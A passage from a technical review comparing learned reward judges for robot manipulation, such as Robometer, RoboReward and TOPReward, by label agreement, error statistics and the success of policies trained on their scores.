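For the new test set, the team recorded successful, suboptimal and failed attempts at each task. The paper gives the set's size as 976 recordings in one place and 571 in another. The table below compares judges by value-order correlation on the successful videos and by how well their final scores rank failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task. The ranking measure is Kendall's $\tau_a$, which counts a tie as neither right nor wrong.

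| Judge | Value-order correlation | Ranking ($\tau_a$) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Without ties, a $\tau_a$ of 0.64 corresponds to 82% of pairs in the right order. Two of the comparisons favour Robometer. RoboReward has only five possible scores, so it produces more ties, which pull $\tau_a$ towards zero. Robo-Dopamine normally receives an image of the goal but was tested without one.

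A comparison of training methods is cleaner because the base model stays the same. With the progress loss alone, Robometer had a value-order correlation of 0.93 and a $\tau_a$ of 0.31. Adding preferences raised $\tau_a$ to 0.54, and adding real and simulated failures raised it to 0.64. The correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout, so evaluating only on successful videos would have shown almost no benefit from preferences and failures.

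The order of the judges also differs from that on RoboRewardBench, where RoboReward 8B was clearly better than the 4B version. In the new scenes, the 4B version ranks attempts slightly better. GPT-5 mini falls from second place to near the bottom, but here it was used through GVL instead of scoring finished episodes. Liang and colleagues also trained a version of Robometer on only RoboReward's data. Its error on RoboRewardBench was 0.75, against 0.845 for RoboReward 4B, which has the same base model. So part of Robometer's advantage comes from its training method rather than its larger dataset.

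Robometer's preference output picked the better of two attempts at the same task 82.5% of the time. When the two videos showed different tasks, it picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. Detecting the wrong task is apparently much easier for the model than ranking two attempts at the right one.

The team also tested instructions by scoring successful videos against the instructions for their own and other tasks. Correct pairings lie on the diagonal of the resulting matrix, and Robometer's scores were more concentrated there than those of the other judges tested. Chen and colleagues ran their own version of this test and measured a share of 0.149 for Robometer, which looks less favourable.

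However, that share does not mean that Robometer usually prefers a wrong instruction. Suppose a judge gives 1.0 to the correct instruction and 0.3 to each of the other 19. The correct one then receives

$$\frac{1}{1+19\times0.3}=0.149,$$

although the judge ranks it first every time. The share measures how far apart the scores are, and it depends on how the researchers convert raw scores into positive weights. It would be more useful to know how often the correct instruction scored highest.

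### TOPReward and success detection

TOPReward requires no training on robot data. Chen and colleagues show a VLM the video so far, state that it completes the task, and measure the probability that the model's next word is "True":

$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction}).$$

They don't ask the model to write a progress number because language models are often unreliable at producing precise numbers. To detect success, they combine two quantities with equal weight. The first is how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" grows from the start of the video to the end. The second is its preference for "Yes" over "No" when asked directly whether the whole video shows the task being completed.

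A test of success detection used 279 attempts on the LeRobot platform, of which 150 succeeded and 129 failed. TOPReward reached an AUROC of 0.965 with a 32B model and 0.939 with an 8B model, compared with 0.930 for Robometer's success output and 0.728 for GVL. GVL had no success score of its own, so the test used its value-order correlation.

By a standard approximation, an AUROC of this size on 279 attempts has a standard error between 0.01 and 0.02. The gap between Robometer and the 8B version of TOPReward is therefore negligible, and the 32B version's lead is suggestive. All three results are good, but they come from one type of robot.

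TOPReward does much worse in other teams' tests. In the Robometer comparison, its $\tau_a$ was only 0.13. That test used the plain "True" score from the 8B model, which may explain some of the difference. In their November 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues had each judge pick the most complete of several attempts at a task, and TOPReward picked correctly less often than random guessing would.

RoboReward, Robometer and TOPReward each came first on a test set that its own developers built. This can happen without unfairness, because developers choose tasks that fit their idea of the problem and know best how to set up their own model. Still, comparisons by people who developed none of the judges being tested deserve more weight.

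### Changes in the wording of an instruction

"Open the middle drawer" and "Pull out the drawer in the middle" describe the same task, so a judge should give a video the same score under both. According to Liang and colleagues' survey, RoboRMBench measures whether scores stay stable when instructions are paraphrased, using 2,390 trajectories. RoboRewardBench cannot test this because each episode has only one instruction. A language model also corrected the spelling and grammar of those instructions, so they are tidier than what people would type.

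Robometer is somewhat sensitive to how a task is described. On a coffee-making task with several steps, Liang and colleagues found that its predicted progress stalled or occasionally fell when the instruction was brief, and rose steadily when it was detailed. The detailed instruction also contained more information, so the comparison does not test paraphrasing alone, but a user could easily write either version.

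A judge that ignores the instruction passes every paraphrase test, so stability under paraphrase is only useful if the judge also responds to changes of meaning. Chen and colleagues tested this for TOPReward on 150 successful videos. Its average score was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, which correspond to probabilities of "True" of about 19% and 0.6%. The judge clearly responds to the instruction, but 19% is low for tasks that the robot had completed, so a threshold of 50% would reject many of them.

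### Real failures look different

A judge can learn to recognise artificial failures, made by clipping, relabelling or reversing videos, without learning what a real failure such as a slipped grasp looks like. A clipped video stops in the middle of a competent movement, but when a policy fails to open a drawer, the gripper may slip off the handle and keep pulling at the air until time runs out. A relabelled video shows a robot skilfully doing a different task, while a failing policy often does nearly the right thing. Reversing a video makes objects return to where they were, which differs from the normal forward motion of an object that a robot drops.

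Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K to test judges on real failures, using 1,117 videos of learned policies across 52 tasks and five types of robot. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved and when it was lost again. The survey compared 27 judges, including general models from 2026 such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

The best judges were good at comparing finished attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, while random choice would be right less than half the time. The 10% of attempts scored highest by either RoboReward or Robometer contained about twice as many full successes as a random 10%.

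Following progress within an attempt was much harder. RoboReward 4B detected 4.4% of the moments when the robot lost progress, and Robometer detected 26.3%. RynnValue-4B, which predicts the time left until completion, detected 50.7%, but only 15.3% of the setbacks it reported were real. A judge that helps choose the best recordings can therefore be a poor source of frame-by-frame rewards.

Detection also depended on the kind of failure. General-purpose models noticed dropped objects far more often than their overall tendency to report setbacks would explain, but noticed objects put in the wrong place barely more often than it would explain. No specialised judge recognised more than half of the wrong placements, though Robometer was among the best. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction.

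Some of the videos do not show enough for any judge to assess the outcome. More than a third of the single-camera views in RRM-Bench-1K showed the outcome only partly or not at all, and none of the judges had a way to report this. When a view contained no evidence about the task, most models that compared two frames still reported progress. RoboRewardBench has few such cases because its rules exclude videos in which the key details are not visible. Its error rates therefore apply to robots with a well-placed camera.

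### Why error rates do not transfer between policies

Even a test set of real failures contains the failures of particular policies. Suppose a judge accepts a share $f_k$ of failures of type $k$, and that type makes up a share $w_k(\pi)$ of the failures of policy $\pi$. The judge's false-positive rate for that policy is

$$\text{FPR}(\pi)=\sum_k w_k(\pi)\,f_k.$$

A judge might accept 2% of attempts in which the robot misses the handle and 60% of those in which it opens the wrong drawer. If 95% of the failures in the test set are missed handles and 5% are wrong drawers, its false-positive rate is $0.95\times0.02+0.05\times0.60=4.9\%$. For a policy whose failures are half missed handles and half wrong drawers, the same judge has a false-positive rate of 31%, solely because the mix of failures is different.

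A small test set may contain no examples of an important type of failure. The demonstration datasets in RoboRewardBench have 83 test episodes each on average. A random sample of that size would miss a failure that occurs in 1% of attempts with probability $0.99^{83}$, or about 43%. Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, warn that many failures in their own training data are rare or specific to one task, and that the judge may not recognise failures outside the common patterns.

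Training on the judge's scores then changes the mix of failures. In the drawer example, opening the wrong drawer accounts for 5% of the failures in the test set but $0.03/0.049=61\%$ of the failures that the judge accepts. Training will therefore tend to make the policy open the wrong drawer more often than the policies in the test set did. The judge accepted 4.9% of failures before training, but the true rate can rise with each round even if the judge stays the same.

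## Testing a judge by the policies it trains

Training a policy on a judge's scores shows directly how the judge's errors affect learning, but it takes far more work than scoring a fixed set of videos. RoboReward needed six training runs on a real robot and 160 test attempts to compare two judges on two tasks.

### Designing the experiment

The experimenter trains several policies on the same task, changing only the source of reward between runs. The starting policy, learning algorithm and training budget stay the same. Afterwards, every trained policy attempts the task from comparable starting positions, and a person or the simulator decides which attempts succeeded. The judge under test must not make that decision, because a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's errors would then look successful.

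Two further conditions make the result interpretable. The untrained starting policy is the floor, since a final success rate of 50% means little if the policy began at 45%. A run with human or simulator rewards is the reference. If that run also fails, the fault probably lies in the algorithm or the budget, not in the judge. With $s_0$ for the success rate of the starting policy, $s_J$ for the rate after training on the judge's scores and $s_H$ for the rate after training on human rewards, the judge recovers a share

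$$\frac{s_J-s_0}{s_H-s_0}$$

of the improvement that human rewards produce. A run that shuffles the rewards among the attempts would be a useful extra control, because any improvement it produced could not come from the judge's verdicts.

### RoboReward on a real arm

Lee and colleagues ran this experiment on a WidowX arm with two tasks: moving a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pulling out a drawer. They started from a diffusion policy, which gradually turns random noise into a movement. The learning algorithm, DSRL, leaves that policy frozen and learns which noise to feed it, so training selects among movements the policy can already produce. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per attempt, and the reward came only at the end of each attempt. The judges, RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, had no extra training for these tasks.

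The table gives the success rate over 20 trials, with a 95% interval calculated from the number of successes.

| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | 95% interval | Open drawer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 1–24% | 10% | 3–30% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 3–30% | 45% | 26–66% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 30–70% | 80% | 58–92% |
| Human | 75% | 53–89% | 90% | 70–97% |

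Training with RoboReward's scores produced 64% of the improvement achieved with human rewards on the first task and 88% on the second. With Gemini's scores, the figures were 7% and 44%. Gemini gave the top score to an attempt that ended with the toy apparently still in the gripper, above the towel. This mistake may help to explain its poor result with the monkey, because a policy trained on such scores gains little extra reward by releasing the toy.

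The human reference might have been higher if the person had given graded scores. The person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while both judges gave scores from 1 to 5, so the comparison changed the form of the reward as well as its source. In the team's simulations, progress scores worked better than success-or-failure verdicts.

### What 20 trials can settle

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ over $n$ trials, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the limits are

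$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 10 successes in 20 trials, this gives about 30% to 70%, and for 15 in 20 about 53% to 89%. These intervals overlap, but that can happen even when the data show that two rates differ, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference. Newcombe's method, a standard way to combine the Wilson limits, puts the advantage of human rewards over RoboReward on the monkey task between −5 and 49 percentage points, so human rewards could be much better or no better. If the true rates were 75% and 50%, an experimenter would need nearly 60 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

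Some of the other comparisons are clearer. RoboReward's improvement over the starting policy on the monkey task is between 18 and 66 points, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead over Gemini on the drawer task is between 5 and 58 points, so it was ahead, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

All these intervals describe particular trained policies, but the aim is to evaluate the judges. Reinforcement learning with the same judge can produce different policies, depending on what the robot happens to try early on. Lee and colleagues averaged their simulated results over three training runs but give a single success rate for each condition on the real robot. A thousand trials of one policy would measure that policy precisely but wouldn't show whether a second training run with the same judge would do as well.

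### Sequential tests and partial credit

An evaluator who fixes the number of trials in advance will run more than necessary when one policy is far better, and may run too few when the policies are close. A sequential test lets the evaluator check the results after every trial and stop early. Ordinary significance tests do not allow this, because repeated checking raises the chance of a false positive. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced a sequential test called STEP for success-or-failure outcomes. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, then developed N-SCORE, which works with any score between fixed limits, including partial credit.

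N-SCORE compares policies in pairs of trials and keeps a running total of evidence, $X$, which starts at 1. After the $n$-th pair,

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\big(1+\xi_n(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big),$$

where $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the scores of the new and the old policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight $\xi_n$, also between 0 and 1, may depend on earlier pairs but not on the current one. If the new policy is no better on average, the expected factor is at most 1. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that $X$ ever reaches 20 to one in twenty. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as $X$ reaches 20 and conclude, with an error rate of at most 5%, that the new policy is better.

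Suppose $\xi$ stays at 0.5 and the scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure. A pair multiplies $X$ by 1.5 if only the new policy opens the drawer, halves it if only the old one does, and leaves it unchanged if the outcomes are equal. Eight pairs in the new policy's favour and none against would be enough, since $1.5^8\approx 26$. With partial credit, pairs in which both policies fail can also provide evidence. If the new policy gets 70% of the way and the old one 10%, $X$ grows by a factor of 1.3.

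Snyder and colleagues applied the tests to another project's existing trials, which compared a pretrained policy with one trained from scratch for each task.

| Method | Rollouts, 5 real tasks | Rollouts, 5 simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP, success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 286 | 598 |

On an apple-cutting task, 50 trials per policy were not enough to separate the two policies by success rate, but 29 were enough when trials were scored with partial credit. On one real and one simulated task, no method produced a decision.

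However, N-SCORE with partial credit tests which policy makes more progress on average, which may not be the policy that succeeds more often. A policy that always stalls 70% of the way through the task scores higher than one that completes 60% of its attempts and makes no progress in the rest. When the experiment is testing a judge, the partial credit must also come from people or the simulator, because the judge's own scores are being checked. The 5% limit also assumes independent trials, so it no longer holds if, for example, the camera slips halfway through a session and affects all the later trials.

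### Robometer as a reward for online learning

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer in several uses, mostly comparing it with RoboReward 4B. They began with two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, and trained each policy from scratch with five random seeds. They chose tasks on which policies trained with a plain success-or-failure reward eventually succeed nearly 100% of the time, so that the comparison measured learning speed rather than final success. Policies trained with a version of Robometer that had seen only data from the same family of simulated tasks needed two to four times fewer samples than those trained with the plain reward.

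On a real Franka arm, the team used DSRL to steer $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot policy. The judge supplied the reward and ended an attempt when it classified it as a success. A person only had to reset the scene. The first task was to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The second task had two stages, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on. The robot moved to the second stage when the judge classified the first as complete. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, about 40 minutes of robot time.

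| Policy | Bowl on table | Corn and lid |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ before training | 20% | 20% |
| After training with RoboReward 4B | 55% | 20% |
| After training with Robometer | 85% | 70% |

These figures also come from 20 trials per policy. By the same calculation as before, the interval for Robometer's lead on the bowl task is 2 to 53 points, which only just excludes zero, while the lead on the corn task is clear. The team summarises the results as a 2.5-fold advantage, which is the average of the two ratios, 1.5 and 3.5. Across both tasks, the success rates are 77.5% and 37.5%, a ratio of about two. The remaining failures could come from Robometer or from the learning algorithm, and a run with human rewards would have helped to identify the cause.

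The verdicts the team recorded during training explain much of the difference. On the bowl task, RoboReward correctly accepted 6 attempts and wrongly accepted 45, so 88% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The robot had often picked up the wrong object and still received a score of 5. Robometer correctly accepted 18 attempts and wrongly accepted none.

A false success ended the attempt before the robot could reach the bowl and rewarded what the robot had just done. Every step before success carried a penalty of 1, partly offset by the judge's progress score, so a policy could avoid further penalties by quickly doing something that the judge wrongly scored as a success. On the corn task, $\pi_0$ tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often gave this a 5, which let the robot go on to the lid. After training, the policy often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack.

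The counts do not fairly compare the judges' error rates, because each judge scored a different policy's attempts. Ending attempts early also allows more attempts within 10,000 steps, and therefore more mistakes. RoboReward's developers trained it to score complete episodes, but here it had to recognise success while the robot was still moving. Repeated checks magnify small error rates. If a judge checked each failing attempt 30 times and had an independent 2% chance of a false success each time, it would accept $1-0.98^{30}$, or about 45%, of those attempts.

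A judge can also improve behaviour without further training of the policy. Liang and colleagues combined Robometer with DreamZero, a model that generates possible future videos and the actions that would lead to them. When Robometer ranked the candidates, success on another task in a cluttered scene rose from 20% to 70%.

### Learning from existing recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and makes no new attempts during training, so it cannot try new behaviour and find situations that the judge scores too highly. A good offline result is therefore weaker evidence that the judge will remain reliable in online training.

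Liang and colleagues tried this on a small SO-101 arm with mixtures of successful and failed demonstrations. For putting bread in an oven, they used 30 successes and 45 failures. For putting a red bowl on a blue plate, they combined data from three tasks in the same cluttered scene, with 20 successes and 15 failures for each task. Policies trained on Robometer's scores succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. Policies trained with RoboReward did about as well as those trained with a plain reward at the end of each recording.

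Part of Robometer's advantage depends on how the algorithm discounts later rewards. The team tried discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 for each judge and kept the best result. Using a single factor fixed in advance could have favoured one judge over another. Robometer did best at 0.9, where a reward 50 steps away counts for only $0.9^{50}\approx0.5\%$ of its value. A reward that arrives only at the end would then hardly influence the first movements, but frame-by-frame progress scores provide rewards much sooner.

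Filtering data is an even less demanding test of a judge, because the judge only selects what the policy will imitate. The team cut 50 recordings of a two-armed robot, each containing five tasks in random order, into 615 segments. Each method picked the 100 segments that best matched an instruction, and the team fine-tuned the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ on each selection. On stirring a pot and opening a red drawer, Robometer's selections led to 4.5 times the success rate of the best alternative on average. Some alternatives found plenty of segments from the right task, but more of these were failed or clumsy attempts. In a smaller check with known labels, each method picked five recordings for the task of unzipping a pencil case. RoboReward picked two failures and three recordings of other tasks, while Robometer, using its progress scores, picked three successes and two imperfect attempts.

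Failure detection involves no policy training, so it tests agreement, though on realistic attempts. The test used 100 recordings from a Franka arm, 70 of them failures. Averaged over seven tasks, Robometer flagged 77% of failures and passed 70% of successes, raising false alarms on the other 30%. RoboReward 4B flagged 69% of failures and passed 63% of successes. GPT-5 mini passed every success but flagged only 20% of failures. These separate rates are more informative than the paper's summary measure, F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Robometer's F1 was 0.81, but a detector that called every attempt a failure would get 0.82 because 70 of the 100 recordings are failures.

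### TOPReward and weighted imitation

Chen and colleagues used TOPReward to decide how strongly a policy should imitate each step of a demonstration. They collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks on an SO-100 arm and fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on them, once with equal weights and once with weights

$$w_t=\min\{e^{0.2(r_t-r_{t-1})},\,2\},$$

where $r_t$ is the log-probability that the task is complete, according to the underlying VLM. A step that leaves $r_t$ unchanged has a weight of 1, and a step that halves the probability has a weight of 0.87. To reach the maximum weight of 2, a step must raise the probability 32-fold.

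The team gave partial credit for completed subtasks and added it up over ten trials, so 10 is the best possible score.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Equal weights | TOPReward weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car in box | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Red cube on green cube | 1.33 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Pen in cup | 1.67 | 5.67 | 6.33 |
| Doll in box | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Pick up cube | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Cube in cup | 4 | 6 | 9 |

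Results were better with the weights on all six tasks. If the weights made no difference and the results were independent, the chance of six gains would be one in 64. Some of the gains are small, and ten trials are too few to measure any of them precisely, but their consistent direction is decent evidence that the weights helped.

The experiment is weaker evidence about TOPReward as a reward model. The policy learns only from human demonstrations, and a bad judge can at most double the weight of some steps and reduce the weight of others. A false positive that would dominate reinforcement learning might have little effect here. The experiment also compares TOPReward's weights with equal weights, not with another judge's. Randomly reassigning TOPReward's weights among the steps would show whether it mattered which steps TOPReward preferred.

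### What a policy's success rate leaves open

Zhang and colleagues point out that the result of such a test depends on exploration, the policy's architecture, how the scene is reset and how the environment behaves. A better policy therefore does not by itself show that the reward measures progress accurately. An accurate judge may still give scores that are too sparse, too noisy or too slow to compute for a robot to learn from.

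Exploration matters because a judge can only reward what the robot tries. The 6,000 steps in the WidowX test allow 86 attempts if almost all of them run to full length. Suppose the judge recognises success perfectly and gives no partial credit. A policy that starts with a 5% success rate will almost certainly succeed at least once, and training can build on that. A policy that starts at 1% and does not improve has a 42% chance of never succeeding ($0.99^{86}\approx0.42$), in which case it would learn nothing even from this perfect judge. Resets also affect the result. If a person always puts the monkey back in the same place, the policy may need to learn only one movement, and much rougher feedback may be enough.

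A poor judge can also pass because the policy has few ways to go wrong. The WidowX drawer task had a single drawer, so the robot could not open the wrong one. A judge that rewarded opening any drawer would have done well there but failed in a kitchen with three drawers. Gemini sometimes scored open and closed drawers wrongly on this task, yet the policy it trained still improved from 10% to 45%. The dish rack and clutter in the Robometer experiment gave the robot more ways to go wrong, and RoboReward 4B's tendency to accept the wrong object became a serious problem. Because DSRL only steers a frozen policy, neither experiment shows what would happen if training could change the policy's movements freely.

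A success rate also doesn't show how the robot completed the task. A policy that opens the drawer gently and one that knocks a can off the table while opening it both count as successful. Liang and colleagues observed that training with Robometer taught the policy to avoid collisions and to stop moving the wrong objects, but neither change would have been clear from the success rates alone. Experimenters can learn more from the same runs by watching the trained policy's attempts and by recording the judge's verdicts during training alongside the true outcomes. On the bowl task, the 55% success rate showed that RoboReward had helped, but only the record of 45 false successes showed that it had also rewarded failed attempts.

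## Whether agreement with labels predicts policy performance

If judges that agree better with labels also train better policies, a benchmark can replace most training runs. Several experiments have measured both label agreement and policy performance for the same judges, and the correlations they found range from strong to weak enough to be due to chance.

### Experiments in which better judges trained better policies

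The strongest correlation comes from simulation. Lee and colleagues used three tasks from Robomimic, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. They fine-tuned a VLM to predict the five-step progress score and saved copies at different stages of training. They measured the mean absolute error of each copy and of the original VLM on held-out episodes, then trained policies to convergence on each judge's scores. Lower-error judges produced better policies, with a correlation of $r=0.83$. A straight-line relationship with judge error therefore accounts for about 69% of the variation in policy performance ($r^2=0.69$).

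This experiment favoured the benchmark in several ways. The held-out episodes showed the same simulated tasks the policies later trained on, and the simulator supplied exact labels. The judges were also versions of one model that differed mainly in how long they had trained. A partly trained judge is probably worse at everything, so almost any measure of agreement would rank it below the finished one. Judges from different developers can have different weaknesses, so ranking them by a single number means weighing one weakness against another. On the real WidowX arm, the judge with the lower benchmark error also trained the better policies, but with only two judges, the two rankings would match half the time by chance.

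*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that differ more. The paper's reward model, also called Grana, is designed for long tasks. It identifies the subtask the robot is working on, estimates progress within it and adds credit for the subtasks already completed. The team measured each judge's root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, on 50 tasks that Grana had not trained on. Each judge then scored the same recorded attempts at two tasks, inserting a star-shaped piece and moving a tube from a box to a rack. The team trained policies on each judge's scores by offline reinforcement learning.

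Four judges were evaluated in both tests. On both tasks, policies trained with a lower-error judge succeeded at least as often as those trained with a higher-error one. Grana had the lowest error, 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its policies succeeded in 65% of attempts with the star and 67% with the tube. The best policies trained with other judges succeeded in 50% and 42%, respectively.

However, this comparison covers only four judges. If error and policy performance were unrelated, four different success rates would still fall in the predicted order one time in 24, and ties make a match more likely. The second task used the same judges, so it adds less evidence than a test with new judges would. The policies had only 20 trials on the first task and 12 on the second, so by Newcombe's method Grana's lead is between −15 and 41 percentage points on the first and between −13 and 55 on the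 second. Cao and colleagues conclude only that progress error can help a developer decide which judges to try first.

Another of their experiments is a reason to keep the conclusion modest. It used progress scores to weight the actions that a policy imitates when learning to assemble a model airplane and a model car. SARM2 was the second most accurate judge on these tasks, after Grana. Policies trained with SARM2's weights succeeded in 33% and 42% of attempts, while policies trained without weights reached 42% on both tasks and those trained with Grana's weights reached 58%. Each rate comes from 12 trials, so 33% and 58% are four and seven successes, but there is no sign that SARM2's weights improved on unweighted training.

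The largest set of labelled rollouts comes from Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*. They trained policies inside a world model, a learned model that generates video of what would happen if the robot took given actions. A judge classified the generated video as success or failure. Separately, they tested two judges on about 10,000 rollouts with known outcomes from each of four suites in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The judges were the general-purpose Qwen3-VL and Robometer, whose training data included LIBERO.

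The table gives the results for two suites, with gains in percentage points of true success. One version of the world model had seen no data from the suite, and the other had seen ten demonstrations. None of the runs used the team's filter for unreliable videos.

| Suite | Judge | Precision | Recall | Gain, no suite data | Gain, ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Qwen3-VL | 90.6% | 91.8% | −0.4 | +10.0 |
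| Object | Robometer | 94.3% | 94.8% | +3.6 | +18.4 |
| Goal | Qwen3-VL | 61.1% | 24.5% | +4.6 | +6.0 |
| Goal | Robometer | 27.5% | 8.9% | +9.6 | +1.0 |

In three of the four comparisons, the judge that agreed better with the labels trained the better policy; the exception was the Goal suite with no suite data. Results on the other two suites, Long and Spatial, were also mixed. Robometer's agreement dropped on both, while Qwen3-VL's stayed high. On Long, policies trained with Robometer gained less than 2 points and those trained with Qwen3-VL gained 10.6. On Spatial, the Robometer policies were slightly better in both world models.

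Each success rate comes from 500 test attempts, so the difference between two policies has a standard error of about three percentage points. Only three of the eight differences are more than twice that size, two on Long and one on Object, and all three favour the judge that agrees better with the labels. The differences that favour the other judge are small enough to be noise.

On the Object suite, the policy trained with Qwen3-VL as judge did not improve without suite data, even though the judge's verdicts had precision and recall above 90%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the world model, which produced poor videos of unfamiliar objects. The labelled rollouts came from the actual simulator, so the test did not measure how well the judge scored the world model's videos during policy training.

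A very poor judge is easy to detect with labels alone. A third judge, a small classifier trained on ten demonstrations per suite, did so badly on labelled rollouts that the team left it out of the large comparison. Policies trained on its verdicts performed worse on average than before training, by 11.7 points in one world model and 3.4 in the other.

### A weak correlation on a real robot

*The Right Kind of Wrong* examines which kinds of failure data are worth collecting for a judge. It adapts Robometer separately with failures from each of four sources: arm movements that a person guided by hand, rollouts of the policy $\pi_0$, videos of people failing the task with their own hands, and a simulated copy of the scene. The four adapted judges and the original Robometer each supplied rewards for training $\pi_0$ on three real tasks: removing a lid, pouring, and stacking cups. The experimenters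 tested each of the 15 resulting policies in 20 blind trials.

The 250 labelled rollouts used to measure agreement came from two policies other than $\pi_0$. The success of the policy a judge trained correlated with how well the judge ranked those rollouts (Kendall's $\tau$; $r=0.40$, $p=0.139$) and, more weakly, with how well it separated successes from failures (AUROC; $r=0.24$, $p=0.391$). Neither correlation is statistically significant.

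The usual 95% confidence intervals for these correlations run from −0.14 to 0.76 and from −0.31 to 0.67. They assume 15 independent observations, but every judge appears three times and every task five times, so the uncertainty is probably larger. The study therefore does not show that agreement fails to predict policy performance. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment with 15 independent pairs would give a significant result only about half the time.

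One of the 15 pairs was a clear failure. On cup stacking, the unadapted judge predicted about 50% progress before any cup had moved, because the scene already contained stacked cups. Training with this judge lowered the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. The interval for that drop is 13 to 61 points, so it is very unlikely to be noise in the trials, but with only one training run, it is unclear how much was bad luck during learning. This was also the only pair that scored poorly both on the benchmark and on the robot, so checking the benchmark first would have given a warning.

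Among the other pairs, the benchmark predicted policy performance poorly. In the paper's example, a person scored a failed pouring attempt at 0.4. The unadapted judge's prediction rose to 0.77, and the judge adapted with simulated failures gave similar predictions. But the policies trained with these judges succeeded in 35% and 60% of attempts, respectively.

The judges supplied only part of the reward in this experiment. A person marked which attempts succeeded. The policy lost 1 point for every step except the one that ended a success, and it also received the judge's predicted progress as reward. All 15 policies therefore learned from correct information about success, which should make the differences between judges smaller and weaken any correlation. This also makes the cup-stacking result more worrying, because the policy got worse even though part of its reward was correct.

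### Range and noise

The two correlations, 0.83 and 0.40, may be compatible because the studies covered different ranges of judge quality. Lee and colleagues included judges that ranged from an untrained VLM to a fully trained one. *The Right Kind of Wrong* used the same benchmark to choose its judges, keeping the amount of data from each source that scored best. Judges adapted with 20 rollouts of $\pi_0$ per task, or with 25 to 30 simulated failures, did worse on the benchmark than the unadapted Robometer, but none of them was used to train a policy. Most of the judges that were used to train policies were therefore adequate.

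A narrower range lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Suppose policy success rises with a judge's accuracy along a straight line of slope $b$, with random scatter $\sigma_e$ around it. If the judges' accuracies have standard deviation $\sigma_x$, then

$$r=\frac{b\,\sigma_x}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.83 corresponds to $b\sigma_x/\sigma_e\approx1.49$. If the judges' accuracies varied only 30% as much, this ratio would be 0.45 and the correlation would drop to 0.41.

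Running only a few trials per policy lowers the correlation further. Over 20 trials, the measured success rate of a policy with a true rate of 60% has a standard error of 11 points. If the true rates varied across policies with a standard deviation of 15 points, this noise alone would reduce a correlation of 0.83 to about 0.67. Trial noise is therefore too small to explain the whole difference, but a narrow range of true success rates could explain it. The real-robot study had both few trials and a narrow range.

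Work on simpler reward models shows the same effect. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of learning a reward from a small number of preference labels on 12 simulated control tasks. The reward models differed in how well they predicted held-out preferences, but the policies trained on them by offline reinforcement learning performed similarly to each other, and about as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. When even the least accurate reward model trains a nearly optimal policy, a more accurate one can improve the policy only slightly.

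A restricted range could plausibly explain the weak correlation, but nobody has tested this directly. The two robot studies also differ in the source of their labels, the policies that produced the labelled rollouts and their use of human rewards during training. The most direct test would be to train policies with the judges that *The Right Kind of Wrong* discarded. If those policies were clearly worse, the correlation would rise, and the restricted range would be the likely reason it was weak before.

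Someone choosing a judge usually has to decide between judges with nearly equal errors, such as RoboReward 8B and GPT-5 mini, since the choice between a trained judge and an untrained one is easy without a benchmark. The real-robot data give little reason to expect such a small difference in error to lead to a difference in policy performance.

### False positives and missed successes

The different consequences of false positives and missed successes are visible in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. The paper introduces Demo2Reward, a method that improves a judge by rewriting its instructions. A VLM first judges clips from a few demonstrations. A second VLM sees examples of its mistakes and proposes a new description of success, which replaces the old one if it gets a better score. That score is

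$$\text{true-negative rate}+0.01\times\text{true-positive rate},$$

where the true-negative rate is the share of incomplete clips that the judge rejects. Removing one percentage point of false positives is therefore worth as much as gaining 100 points of true positives.

The table shows the effect on two simulated tasks, putting a can in its place and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, so random guessing gives 50%.

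| Task | Instructions | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
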